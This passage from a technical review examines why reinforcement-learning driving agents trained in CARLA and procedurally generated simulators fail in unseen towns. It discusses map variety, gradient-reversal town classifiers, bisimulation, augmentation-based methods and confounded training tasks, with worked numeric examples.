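*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) again used Towns 1 and 2, with segmentation images, which remove colour, texture and weather. Its standard agent learned a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trained partly on those predictions. It succeeded on a lane-following task 100% of the time in Town 1 and 89% in Town 2. The 11-point drop must come from something other than surface appearance, such as the layout, the traffic or the position of objects in the image. The task was fairly simple, with four fixed routes, three steering positions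 and no brake.

Other agents first explored Town 1 without any driving reward. In the most successful version, eight small networks predicted what would come next, and the agent earned reward for reaching situations where their predictions differed. After brief training on the driving reward, this agent scored 98% in Town 1 and 94% in Town 2. On a second task, avoiding collisions, its score fell 2 points from Town 1 to Town 2, compared with 4 for the standard agent.

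The smaller drops fit policy confounding, in which an agent that settles into fixed habits stops encountering situations where its cues conflict. Exploration can expose it to such situations without a second map. But two other exploration rewards led to larger drops in collision avoidance (5 and 8 points) than the standard agent's, so the kind of exploration evidently matters.

### Three towns and two kinds of traffic light

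Toromanoff and colleagues also compared training in one town with training in three. Some CARLA towns have European traffic lights, and others have American ones, which stand on the far side of the junction and are harder to see. One agent trained only in Town 5, and the other trained in Towns 2, 4 and 5. Town 2 has European lights, and Towns 4 and 5 have American ones. Each test drive included ten intersections, and the score is the percentage that the agent crossed.

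| Training towns | Unseen European town | Unseen American town |
|---|---|---|
| Town 5 | 2.4 | 42.6 |
| Towns 2, 4 and 5 | 58.4 | 36.2 |

The best agents trained in Town 5 crossed about 75% of the intersections there, but their success rate fell by over 30 points even in another American town. Training in three towns, two of them American, did not reduce that loss. Success in the new American town was 6 points lower after this training, but the decline is probably noise, since repeated runs in a related experiment had a standard deviation of about 8 points halfway through training. The additional training towns produced a large gain only in the European town.

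The three-town agent's gain more likely came from the European town in its training than from extra practice. Its other advantages included 50 million training steps instead of 20 million and a larger memory of past experience, but if extra practice were the main reason for the gain, its score in the American town should have risen too.

The evidence that the traffic lights themselves made the difference is less certain. A test drive ended early only if the car left the road, so an agent could run red lights and still cross intersections. A score of 2.4% means the agent usually left the road or got stuck before the first intersection. Towns 1 and 2, which have European lights, also have single-lane roads, whereas Town 5 is mainly multi-lane. The image-processing part had apparently trained on pictures from Town 2 in both cases, so the one-town agent probably failed because of how its last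 layers used what that part detected.

### Roads from a generator

Three towns are too few to show how performance depends on the number of maps, and CARLA has only about ten, all designed by hand. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, by Li, Peng and colleagues, introduces PGDrive, a simulator that generates its own maps. It builds them from seven types of road block, including curves, roundabouts, ramps and intersections. The generator picks a type at random, chooses details such as length and curvature, and attaches the block to the existing road. If the new block overlaps the road, it tries another, and after enough failures it removes the previous block and continues from there.

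The researchers trained agents on seven sets of maps, ranging in size from one map to 1,000, and tested them on the same unseen maps. They ran each experiment five times with each of two algorithms, PPO and SAC. Agents trained on a single map did well on that map and much worse on the test maps. As the number of training maps grew, success on the test maps rose, and the agents crashed and left the road less often. Performance on the training maps declined somewhat, until it nearly matched performance on the test maps. This decline is expected if memorising individual maps was becoming less useful.

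These agents received 240 simulated laser distances, the car's own state, points along the planned route, and the positions and headings of the four nearest vehicles. They had no camera, so sky and building textures cannot explain the gap. The agents may have memorised the geometry of a particular road, or never practised the types of block missing from it. Training on more maps can correct both problems, so an improvement does not show that an agent had relied on irrelevant features.

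Safety followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment with obstacles on the road, counting crashes and letting the agent continue after each one. Agents trained on few maps crashed rarely in training but often in testing, and the difference shrank as the number of maps increased. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty for crashes during training to keep their number near a set limit reduced crashes on test maps by about half. It also overfitted when trained on few maps, so a low crash count in training did not reliably predict safety on new maps.

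The arrangement of the roads mattered as well as their number. One agent trained on 300 maps with one block each, and another on 100 maps with three blocks each, 300 blocks in total for each agent. Both learned their training tasks, but the agent trained on three-block maps did better on new three-block maps. It had practised the transitions between blocks, such as leaving a curve and entering a roundabout.

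Varying the traffic density during training also helped. Agents trained at densities from 0 to 0.4 vehicles per 10 metres of lane did better than agents trained only at 0.1, even at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which neither group had seen in training.

*MetaDrive* (2021) describes similar gains from larger and more varied training sets, on both generated roads and roads imported from real-world data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) covers a much wider range of training set sizes. In it, copies of one policy drive the cars and learn from encounters with each other. The policy caused a collision in 14% of tests after training on 10 scenarios, and in 0.5% to 1% after training on 50,000. When the other cars followed recorded human drives instead, the same increase in training scenarios reduced the collision rate from 25.2% to 2%.

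On average over that range, each tenfold increase in scenarios cut the at-fault collision rate by a little more than half. The benefit of each added scenario therefore shrank quickly, but the rate was still falling at 50,000 scenarios. Each scenario also has its own starting positions and speeds, so some of the benefit may come from more varied traffic rather than from the maps.

### Double lines and single lines

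Training maps can also lack one form of a feature that the agent needs to recognise. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in CARLA to steer a full-size car. At first they used only Towns 1 and 2, where all the road markings are double lines, and the resulting policies did not respond to single lines in footage from real roads.

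The policies had learned to use road markings, which are relevant to steering, but recognised them only in the form they took in training. A test in a held-out town could have missed this problem. Town 1 and Town 2 both have double lines, so an agent trained in one and tested in the other could pass without having learned what a single line means.

The researchers built new maps with single lines and added them to the training set, which fixed the problem. They don't report success rates from before and after the change, and the new maps also resembled the real test area, so the size of the effect is unknown.

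Varying the training images also helped. Osiński and colleagues normally trained with ten weather settings, two levels of graphics quality and randomly altered camera images. A model they trained with one weather setting, low graphics quality and unaltered images learned faster but did worse in a held-out town with new weather. It was also the worst of the ten models they tested on a real car, over nine routes totalling about 2.5 kilometres.

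### Unseen towns in 2026

Some recent agents do well in new towns after training in only one. For example, the LiDAR (laser-ranging) policy in *CORAL* completed 99% of its drives in Town 5, where it trained, and an average of 87% in seven unseen towns: 98% in Town 6, 97% in Town 10, 94% in Town 3, 93% in Town 1, 83% in Town 2, 78% in Town 7 and 68% in Town 4.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of agents that drive from camera images. The policy's input is a list of 99 numbers, of which 64 are LiDAR distances and the others include the next ten points of the planned route, the car's offset from that route, the curvature of the road ahead and the colour of the traffic light. A camera agent has to work out most of this from pixels, and might pick up a misleading cue while doing so.

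The LiDAR may contribute very little, since a version trained without it had a 98% success rate in Town 5. The test streets contained no other vehicles or pedestrians, so a car that followed the route accurately rarely needed to detect obstacles.

The task is much easier without traffic. Three agents in *DriveVLM-RL* completed 70% to 90% of their test routes in Town 2 when the streets were empty, 40% to 57% with 20 other vehicles, and 20% to 33% with 40. The drives in *CORAL* were also only 100 to 150 metres long, with no changes in weather, and running a red light did not count as a failure. The policy ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met, including 71 of 176 in the training town.

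*CORAL* includes two agents with cameras, which reached 5% and 10% on the longest routes in Town 5. It did not test them in other towns, and their rewards also differed. Each system had only one training run. The study therefore does not show which part of the design made the policy work in new towns. One plausible reason is that most of the policy's input describes the route relative to the car, which looks much the same in any town.

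How hard a town is also depends on the agent and the task. Town 4 was the hardest for the LiDAR policy and Town 3 was among the easiest. But the agent in *Dreaming Across Towns*, whose training discourages features specific to one town, succeeded 86% of the time in Town 4 and 37% in Town 3. An agent's result in one unseen town may therefore be a poor predictor of its result in another.

### Why variety works, and when it fails

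Training on more maps helps an agent ignore an irrelevant cue if the cue does not match the right action in some of them. In the linear controller's braking example, one scene signal always equals the vehicle signal in the first town, and training ends with a weight of one half on each. Suppose half of the training frames now come from a second town, where the scene signal is always zero.

In the second town the car brakes with half the force it needs, so training raises the weight on the vehicle signal. The car then brakes too hard in the first town, so training lowers the weight on the scene signal. The only weights that give the right force in both towns are 1 for the vehicle and 0 for the scene. If 2% of the frames come from the second town, training still ends at these weights, but the correction takes about 19 times as long.

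If the scene signal also equals the vehicle signal in the second town, the weights stay at one half each, and training on a hundred more towns of the same kind would not change them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this kind of failure in CoinRun, the platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, while obstacles and enemies varied. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so its skills worked in the new levels even though the goal it had learned did not.

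Much less variety was enough once it affected the right feature. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level even when the training coins appeared only in its last fifth.

The amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent did better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore rely on a cue that is already unreliable in training.

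Training on more maps also cannot correct a mistaken reward. Osiński and colleagues rewarded their policy for following straight lines between checkpoints. On one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed the kerb, and the real car later drove over the kerb in a similar way. The policy had practised on many other bends where it could stay off the kerb, but it did not apply that learning to the bend with the faulty reward.

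For the left-turn agents, additional towns would therefore help most if they changed where the sidewalk appears when a gap opens. Training the unguided agent in several such towns, with the same total number of steps, would show whether map variety can match gaze guidance. But if the first safe gap came after about the same delay in every town, the agent could still learn to wait that long and then go, without watching the traffic.

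## Training an agent not to recognise its town

More training towns help only if the misleading cue fails in some of them. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon tried to remove such cues directly. They trained agents in two towns and penalised the network for keeping information that reveals which town the car is in. Together with a second training signal, this penalty raised success considerably in both unseen towns they tested. But simpler methods, such as varying the brightness and sharpness of the training images, achieved most of the same gain.

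### An agent that trains on its own predictions

The agents are variants of Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Dreamer adds a world model to the usual actor and critic. The world model compresses each camera image into a state and predicts how that state will change after an action and what reward will follow.

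The world model learns from recorded driving. The actor and critic then learn from sequences of states and rewards that the world model generates, so training them needs no further simulation. In the CARLA study, each sequence lasts 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, and the critic estimates the rewards after that. When driving, the actor chooses each action from the current state without planning ahead.

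The world model also learns to reconstruct the camera image from its state. This keeps the state informative, but the reconstruction has to include buildings and sky as well as lane markings. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) points out that reconstruction compresses an image without removing details irrelevant to the task, which may lead to overfitting.

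### Predicting the content of future views

The first added loss uses OpenCLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. It turns an image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that describes the image's content. Khanzada and Kwon added a small network that condenses part of the world model's state into a semantic feature, sₜ, also 512 numbers long. Starting from frame t, the world model steps forward using the actions the car actually took, and further layers predict the embedding v of the frame h steps later:

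L_sem = average over h = 1, …, 5 of (1 − cos(v̂ₜ₊ₕ, vₜ₊ₕ))

Here v̂ is the predicted embedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Five steps last a quarter of a second, in which a car at 16 km/h moves about a metre. The view hardly changes in that time, so the loss probably helps sₜ describe the present scene more than it improves foresight.

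The prediction also uses a running average of the last ten frames or so. This average can supply the general look of the town, so sₜ doesn't have to.

### Reversing a gradient

The second loss comes from a classifier that receives sₜ and outputs a probability for each training town. For one frame it is

L_adv = −log P(correct town)

which is close to 0 for a confident, correct classifier and 0.69 for one that gives each town 50%. The total is

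L = L_world + 0.3 × L_sem + L_adv

where L_world is Dreamer's ordinary loss for the world model.

The classifier should lower L_adv, while the layers that produce sₜ should raise it. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a way to do both in a single training step. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the features and the classifier. In the forward direction it changes nothing. In the backward direction, when the gradient returns from the classifier, it multiplies the gradient by −γ. With a step size μ, the updates are

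classifier: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_d

layers before it: θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_rest/∂θ_f − γ ∂L_adv/∂θ_f)

where L_rest is the rest of the loss.

An invented example shows one step in numbers. Suppose sₜ is a single number, s = wx, and the cue x is 1 in every frame from Town 5 and −1 in every frame from Town 6. The classifier's probability for Town 5 is 1/(1 + e^(−cs)). Let w and c both start at 1, with γ = 1, μ = 0.5 and no other losses. For a frame from Town 5:

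1. The feature s is 1, the classifier gives Town 5 a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.
2. The gradient of the loss is −0.27 for both c and w.
3. The classifier's weight c moves against its gradient, from 1 to 1.13.
4. The reversal layer turns the gradient for w into +0.27, so w moves from 1 to 0.87.

The reversal keeps the probability for Town 5 at about 0.73 even though the classifier has improved. Without it, w would also have risen to 1.13, and the probability to 0.78.

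Further steps bring w to zero, where s no longer reveals the town. But w does not stop there, because a classifier that is wrong has a higher loss than one that is unsure. It becomes negative until the classifier adapts, and the two weights can go on chasing each other. In the CARLA study, γ starts at zero, so that an untrained classifier has little influence, and follows the schedule

γ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

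where p is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

Ganin and Lempitsky designed the method for cases where unlabelled images from the test domain are available. Their classifier compared those images with the training images, and they relate the method to a bound of the form

test error ≤ training error + ½d + C

where d measures how well classifiers of a certain kind can separate the two domains' features. Reversal helps by reducing d. In the CARLA study, both of the classifier's towns are training towns. The reversed gradient makes Towns 5 and 6 harder to tell apart, but it does not measure or directly reduce the distance from either of them to an unseen town.

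### Four towns without traffic

Khanzada and Kwon trained the agents in Towns 5 and 6 and tested them in Towns 3 and 4. The tests used six fixed routes per town, always at noon in clear weather, with no other vehicles or pedestrians. Training lasted 500,000 steps, about seven hours of driving. The policy received a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels and chose among 147 combinations of steering and pedal. The reward favoured progress along the route at 18 km/h and penalised leaving the lane or colliding. A drive succeeded if the car came within two metres of the goal.

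Khanzada and Kwon trained each variant with five seeds and tested each agent on 60 drives in each unseen town. Every 10,000 steps, they measured the agent's success on 20 drives in the training towns to choose which version to test. They do not report these success rates, so it is unknown how much performance dropped between the training towns and the unseen ones. If the plain agent also did badly in Towns 5 and 6, the added losses may have helped the other agents learn to drive rather than to generalise.

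The policy also receives no directions. The simulator computes the reward from a planned path, but the camera image may not show whether that path turns or goes straight at a junction. The training towns had only 12 routes, so an agent could learn the right turns by recognising the place. This may have helped in training, but it does not help in a new town. Town 3's roundabout and large junctions probably offer more wrong turns than Town 4's highway, which may be one reason success was lower in Town 3.

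### Success in the unseen towns

The table gives success rates in percent, with 95% intervals across the five seeds.

| Agent | Town 3 | Town 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Dreamer | 5.3 (2.4 to 8.2) | 33.4 (32.3 to 34.5) |
| With altered images | 29.5 (27.6 to 31.4) | 80.0 (77.5 to 82.5) |
| With the adversarial loss on the actor's own input | 28.3 (23.5 to 33.1) | 82.5 (79.3 to 85.7) |
| With both added losses on sₜ | 36.6 (30.5 to 42.7) | 85.6 (84.0 to 87.2) |

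The combined method had the highest success in both towns. In comparisons between agents with the same seed, it led the altered-image method by 7.1 points in Town 3 and 5.6 in Town 4, and the purely adversarial method by 8.3 and 3.1 points. The intervals for all four differences exclude zero.

Either simpler method alone achieved about three quarters of the combined method's gain in Town 3 and about nine tenths of it in Town 4. Altering images with random brightness, contrast, blur and noise helped even though it cannot teach an agent a new road layout. Much of the plain agent's failure may therefore have come from the towns' textures and buildings, which differed even though the weather was the same everywhere. Another possible explanation is that the altered images made training work better in general. Khanzada and Kwon did not combine altered images with the two added losses.

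The results for individual routes make the combined method's lead less secure. On one of the six routes in Town 4, the combined agents succeeded 89% of the time, while the agents with altered images never did. On another, the combined agents succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 96% for altered images. Results on the other four routes were nearly equal, so the lead comes from one large gain outweighing one large loss. The intervals across seeds reflect how much training runs vary, but a different choice of routes could have reversed the order.

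In Town 3 the combined method had some success on all six routes, at rates from 23% to 69%, whereas altered images worked on two routes and failed completely on the other four. However, the combined method's six rates average 43%, which is inconsistent with its overall rate of 36.6%, and no plausible imbalance in how often each route came up would explain the difference. The other agents' route figures agree with their totals to within about two points.

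### Removing one part at a time

Khanzada and Kwon also tested seven ablations, variants that leave out or change parts of the method. Success rates are again in percent, with 95% intervals.

| Variant | Town 3 | Town 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra layers, no added losses | 10.5 (3.7 to 17.3) | 54.7 (52.0 to 57.4) |
| Embedding prediction only | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) | 53.4 (50.2 to 56.6) |
| Adversarial loss on sₜ only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
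| Both losses, plus town classification from the running average | 8.2 (5.0 to 11.4) | 56.9 (54.7 to 59.1) |
| Actor uses sₜ, no added losses | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.7) | 38.8 (35.6 to 42.0) |
| Actor uses sₜ, all losses, weak reversal | 3.1 (0.6 to 5.6) | 49.1 (46.5 to 51.7) |
| Actor uses sₜ, all losses, strong reversal | 0.7 (0.0 to 2.1) | 53.8 (49.6 to 58.0) |

The first row is hard to explain. In that variant, no loss trains the extra layers, and the actor and critic do not use their output. The agent should therefore match the plain one apart from chance, yet it succeeded 21 points more often in Town 4. Variation between seeds is far too small to explain the gap. Either the implementation differs from the description, or a change that should have no effect can shift success by 20 points. In the second case, a lead of 3 to 8 points is not strong evidence for a particular loss. Embedding prediction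 alone did no better than adding these untrained layers.

With only the adversarial loss on sₜ, the agents barely moved, averaging about 1 km/h and covering 22 metres per drive in Town 3 and 28 in Town 4. Khanzada and Kwon suggest that the reversed gradient suppressed or distorted information needed for driving, because no other loss required sₜ to describe the scene.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another example of a representation that lacks such an anchor in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*. They trained world models to learn the state without reconstructing images, using recordings of a block-pushing task called Push-T. When they rendered the recordings in 24 visual styles instead of one, success fell from 72% to 9%, although the movements were identical and the test used styles from training. They then added a loss for predicting which action had led from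 one state to the next, and success with 24 styles rose to 77%.

They argue that a world model can make prediction easy by mapping different outcomes to the same state. If steering left and steering right both lead to state z, the model predicts z perfectly, but no network can recover from z which way the car steered. A loss for predicting the action penalises this. In the CARLA agent, the image embeddings may similarly prevent sₜ from losing too much information.

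A missing anchor doesn't fully explain the collapse, though. The actor does not use sₜ, so the extra layers could have removed information about the town without affecting the driving, by making sₜ the same for every frame. The damage must have come from the reversed gradient that passed through those layers into the world model, where image reconstruction still acted as an anchor. The purely adversarial baseline drove well with the same loss applied at the same strength directly to the actor's input. The ablations therefore show that this adversarial loss failed by itself in one position, at the one strength tested, but not that adversarial training always needs a second loss.

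### What a town label can remove

With no vehicles present, the roads and lane markings are the relevant objects, so the agent is right to attend to them. The study therefore tests whether the agent relies on cues specific to a town, but not whether it ignores traffic. An agent could pass this test and still use the sidewalk, rather than other vehicles, to decide when to turn left.

A cue that identifies the town can also matter for driving. Suppose that a junction is visible in 30% of frames from Town 5 and 5% of frames from Town 6. A feature that signals a junction then helps identify the town, so the adversarial loss penalises it, even though the car needs it to drive. This problem didn't arise when Li, François-Lavet and colleagues applied gradient reversal to simulated control tasks with four training backgrounds and two unseen ones, because the backgrounds never affected the right action.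 Their agents had a smaller gap between training and test reward than agents trained with the same algorithm without the adversarial loss.

The opposite error, keeping a misleading cue, is also possible when the cue works equally well in both training towns. Such a cue does not help the classifier tell the towns apart, so the adversarial loss does not remove it.

Li, François-Lavet and colleagues also plotted their agents' internal features for unseen backgrounds. The standard agent's features differed by background, while the adversarial agent's largely overlapped. Khanzada and Kwon did not check this in Towns 3 and 4. They recorded only how well the classifier could tell Town 5 from Town 6 during training, and they note that this is not evidence of invariance to new towns. Even a low score would apply only to sₜ, not to the state that the actor uses, which must still contain enough detail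 to reconstruct the image.

A more direct check would be to freeze the trained agents and train a new classifier to identify all four towns from the actor's input. If the classifier could identify them as easily for the combined agent as for the plain one, something other than a failure to recognise the town would have to explain the combined agent's better driving.

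## Sun, clouds and brightness: separating the scene from the task

When a driving agent succeeds less often in a new town, researchers can rarely trace the drop to a single cause. Two experiments in CARLA avoid this problem because the researchers chose the irrelevant feature themselves. In one, the sun, rain, clouds and shadows vary independently of the driving task. In the other, a feature such as brightness is correlated with the traffic during training, and the researchers reverse the correlation at test time. The two setups harm an agent in different ways, and randomly altering the training images helps mainly with the first.

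### Scenes with the same consequences

Two highway scenes with different clouds are equivalent for a driver if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to scenes that are again equivalent. This relation is called bisimulation. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used it to train an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, z. For pairs of scenes i and j from past driving, they minimised

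(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW)²

where ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ is the distance between the two lists, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and W is the distance between the network's predictions of what comes next.

Suppose a noon frame and a dusk frame of the same empty road earn the same reward, and the two predictions are 0.2 apart. With γ = 0.99, the encoder's lists for the two frames should also be about 0.2 apart. If they are 3 apart, the loss is about 7.9, and training pulls them together. A frame with a wall ahead leads to different rewards, so its list stays apart from the other two. Unlike Dreamer's world model, this encoder doesn't have to reconstruct the clouds.

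The agents drove along Town 4's figure-of-eight highway among 20 other vehicles, using five roof cameras that together covered 300 degrees. The reward was the distance travelled along the highway, minus penalties for collisions and steering. After 100,000 training steps, the bisimulation agent drove 179 metres on average and met a 100-metre success criterion in 24% of drives. An agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without the added loss, drove 123 metres on average and succeeded in 12%.

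This lead may reflect faster learning more than better final driving. *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes learning even a basic driving policy in 100,000 steps as a challenge. In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) made small changes to the network and trained for 500,000 steps. Plain SAC earned a reward of 168, and the bisimulation agent earned 160.

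Bertran and colleagues also found a flaw in the loss, which compares scenes using separately sampled actions. If the car brakes in one copy of a scene and accelerates in the other, the rewards differ and the loss pushes two identical scenes apart. They corrected this by using the same random numbers to choose both actions. In a simulated ball-catching task with moving video backgrounds, this and related corrections raised the average reward from 132 to 735.

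### Self-Predictive Dynamics

*Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a later method that compares two altered versions of the same image instead of two different scenes. Kim, Ha and Kim presented it at a conference in 2022 and posted it again with a supplement in June 2025, but the experiments date from 2022.

Altering training images in this way is called augmentation. The weak version of each image is only shifted by a few pixels. The strong version is shifted and also altered in one of four ways, chosen at random: it is turned grey, its colours are changed, a coloured patch is added, or a random filter distorts its textures. The encoder turns the two versions into lists zʷ and zˢ, and three added losses shape those lists.

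The first loss involves a discriminator, D, a small network that gives each list a score and learns to score weak versions higher than strong ones. The encoder learns to reverse that order:

discriminator: −log σ(D(zʷ) − D(zˢ))

encoder: −log σ(D(zˢ) − D(zʷ))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are 1 and 0, the discriminator's loss is 0.31 and the encoder's is 1.31. If the encoder makes the lists identical, both losses are 0.69. This resembles the town classifier of Khanzada and Kwon, but the labels come from the alterations, so one town is enough.

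The second loss is inverse prediction, in which a network takes the weak version of one frame and the strong version of the next and predicts which action the car took. It does the same with the versions swapped. The movement of the lane markings helps the network predict whether the car steered left, but a cloud does not. The third loss is forward prediction, in which another network takes the current list and the predicted action and predicts the next list. The policy trains only on the weak versions.

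In a simulated walking task, the discriminator alone gave the worst results of the variants tested, and adding inverse prediction improved them greatly. Khanzada and Kwon's agents similarly failed when trained with only an adversarial loss on the added feature. In a left turn, however, inverse prediction does little to make the encoder represent oncoming cars, because those cars don't help predict how hard the agent pressed the throttle. The encoder has to learn about them mainly from the reward.

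### Driving under a changing sky

Kim and colleagues used the same highway task and 100,000 training steps, with three seeds per method. The sun, rain, clouds and shadows changed between and during drives. Their agent learned fastest and reached the highest average reward. SODA, another method that uses strongly altered images, came close. The researchers show these rewards only as curves.

They describe no held-out weather for this task, so the result measures learning amid distractions, not the drop in performance from training to test. Other studies do hold out weather. Delavari and colleagues describe one that trains an agent in Town 7 in the late evening and tests it at clear noon or in heavy rain.

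Kim and colleagues also measured how much the agent's internal list varies when only irrelevant things change. They collected 50 observations from nearly the same spot at each of three places, with different sun, clouds, rain, and types and colours of car, and calculated the average distance between the lists. The table gives each distance as a multiple of the distance for their own method.

| Method | Highway | Town | Bridge |
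|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unaltered images | 3.86 | 6.23 | 3.82 |
| DrQ, shifted images | 2.20 | 3.57 | 1.61 |
| CURL, matches altered copies of an image | 2.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 |
| PAD, continues to adapt at test time | 1.83 | 2.47 | 1.41 |
| SODA, strongly altered images | 1.74 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| Self-Predictive Dynamics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kim and colleagues believe that the small distances explain their method's higher reward. The ranking fits, since SODA comes second on both measures. But an encoder that produced the same list for every image would have a distance of zero and could not drive. The distances need to be compared with how far the list moves when something relevant changes, such as a car appearing ahead. An encoder whose list moves by 4 when the sky changes and by 40 when a car appears separates scene from task better than one whose list moves by 1 in both cases.

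### Distractions during training

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues separates difficulty in learning from difficulty at test time. They trained simulated robots in front of moving coloured circles or real driving videos, neither of which affects the robot. These are the average rewards, out of a maximum of 1,000, for a robot finger that has to spin an object.

| Method | Circles in training and test | Circles in training, video at test | Video in training and test |
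|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 400 | 125 | 289 |
| DrQ | 665 | 661 | 205 |
| PAD | 690 | 690 | 3 |
| SODA | 736 | 653 | 59 |
| Self-Predictive Dynamics | 984 | 893 | 983 |

DrQ, PAD and SODA performed well when a background video first appeared at test time, but learned very little when it was there from the start of training. All three also did better with the video only at test time in the other four tasks of the main comparison. For these methods, a complicated, irrelevant background therefore did more damage by obstructing learning than by being new. Only plain SAC and Self-Predictive Dynamics in the table lost more reward when the background changed at test time.

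The braking example from the linear controller suggests why. Suppose the policy computes b = w₀x + w₁z, where x is the force needed and z is now a scene signal that varies independently of x around zero. An update may raise w₁ on one frame because z happens to be high when the car brakes too gently, then lower it on another. Averaged over many frames, training moves w₁ towards zero, but the fluctuations slow learning. If z always equalled x, the reward would not correct the policy's reliance on z.

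### Brightness tied to traffic

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents tasks of that second kind. In its main example, roads are busy by day and quiet at night. Light and traffic are correlated because of human activity, not because light causes traffic. Such a hidden common cause is called a confounder, and it can change, as when a special event fills the roads at night.

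They built four driving tasks in CARLA, planting the correlations on purpose as Gong and colleagues did with their icons.

| Task | During training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Many cars by day, none in the evening | None by day, many in the evening |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | Trucks are fast, motorcycles slow |
| Crossing | A pedestrian crosses only on green | The pedestrian crosses on red |
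| Behavior | The other car always accelerates | The other car slows down to block the agent |

The next table gives average rewards as a fraction of the standard SAC agent's reward in training conditions. "Robust" is the method Ding and colleagues proposed, and "bisimulation" is the method of Zhang and colleagues.

| Task | Standard, training | Standard, test | Bisimulation, training | Bisimulation, test | Robust, training | Robust, test |
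|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CarType | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Crossing | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

Brightness gives the clearest evidence that an agent relies on an irrelevant feature. If day and evening are equally common, the test has the same traffic as training and differs only in light. A policy that ignored the light would earn the same reward in training and in the test, so the standard agent's 44% loss of reward must come from using the light. The left-turn study did not have this control.

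Behavior is harder to interpret because a car braking in front of the agent is a new traffic situation, and the standard agent may fail because it never had to react to one. Ding and colleagues class Behavior and Crossing as cases where both linked features matter to the task, so the agent cannot solve them by ignoring one. They also found that penalising large weights in the standard agent's first layer, which encourages it to use fewer inputs, made it more robust in the tasks with an irrelevant feature but not in the others.

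The bisimulation agent did little to solve the problem, although in theory its representation should keep only what affects reward. The theory assumes correct distances, which the encoder can learn only from scenes seen in training. If every evening road in training is empty, the encoder can distinguish busy roads from empty ones by brightness or by the cars themselves, and both may satisfy the loss. The agent also received less reward than the standard agent in training, so part of its low test reward comes from poor learning.

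### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training maximises the average reward under training conditions. Ding and colleagues instead maximise the reward under the least favourable change in the hidden cause:

max over π of min over P in U of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where π is the policy, P is how often each value of the hidden cause occurs, and U contains every P within a chosen distance of the training one. The minimum could be a world where evenings are busy, so a policy that speeds up whenever it is dark scores badly.

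Earlier robust methods also optimize for a worst case, but they allow small changes to everything the agent observes or to how the world responds. Ding and colleagues prove by example that this can fail. In their example, one early choice determines all later rewards, and the right choice depends on a hidden cause that has only one value in training. Over 100 steps, an agent that always makes the choice that worked in training earns 100 in training but at most 25.75 in the worst case. An agent that chooses at random earns 50.5 whatever happens. Getting that guarantee means giving up about half of the training reward, and no policy can avoid this loss without observing the hidden cause.

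The driving tasks are less severe because the agent can observe the traffic directly. It can ignore the light and still drive well in both conditions, so the robust agent gave up little training reward, though it learned more slowly than the standard agent.

### Swapping one number between samples

Nobody can list every possible change in a hidden cause, so the practical method makes altered training samples. The agent's input is a list of 24 numbers in Brightness and 12 in the other driving tasks. For a randomly chosen number i in a sample, the method looks through the batch for another sample k that maximises

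(difference in number i)² / (sum of squared differences in all the other numbers)

and copies number i from it. The result should differ a lot in one respect and remain plausible in the others.

Suppose a daytime sample has brightness 1, distance to the nearest car 0.3 and own speed 0.5, and two evening samples are (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.1). Their ratios for brightness are about 2.0 (1/0.49) and 1.5 (1/0.65). The method copies the brightness value from the first evening sample, which has the higher ratio, and produces (0, 0.3, 0.5), an evening scene with a car nearby that never appeared in training.

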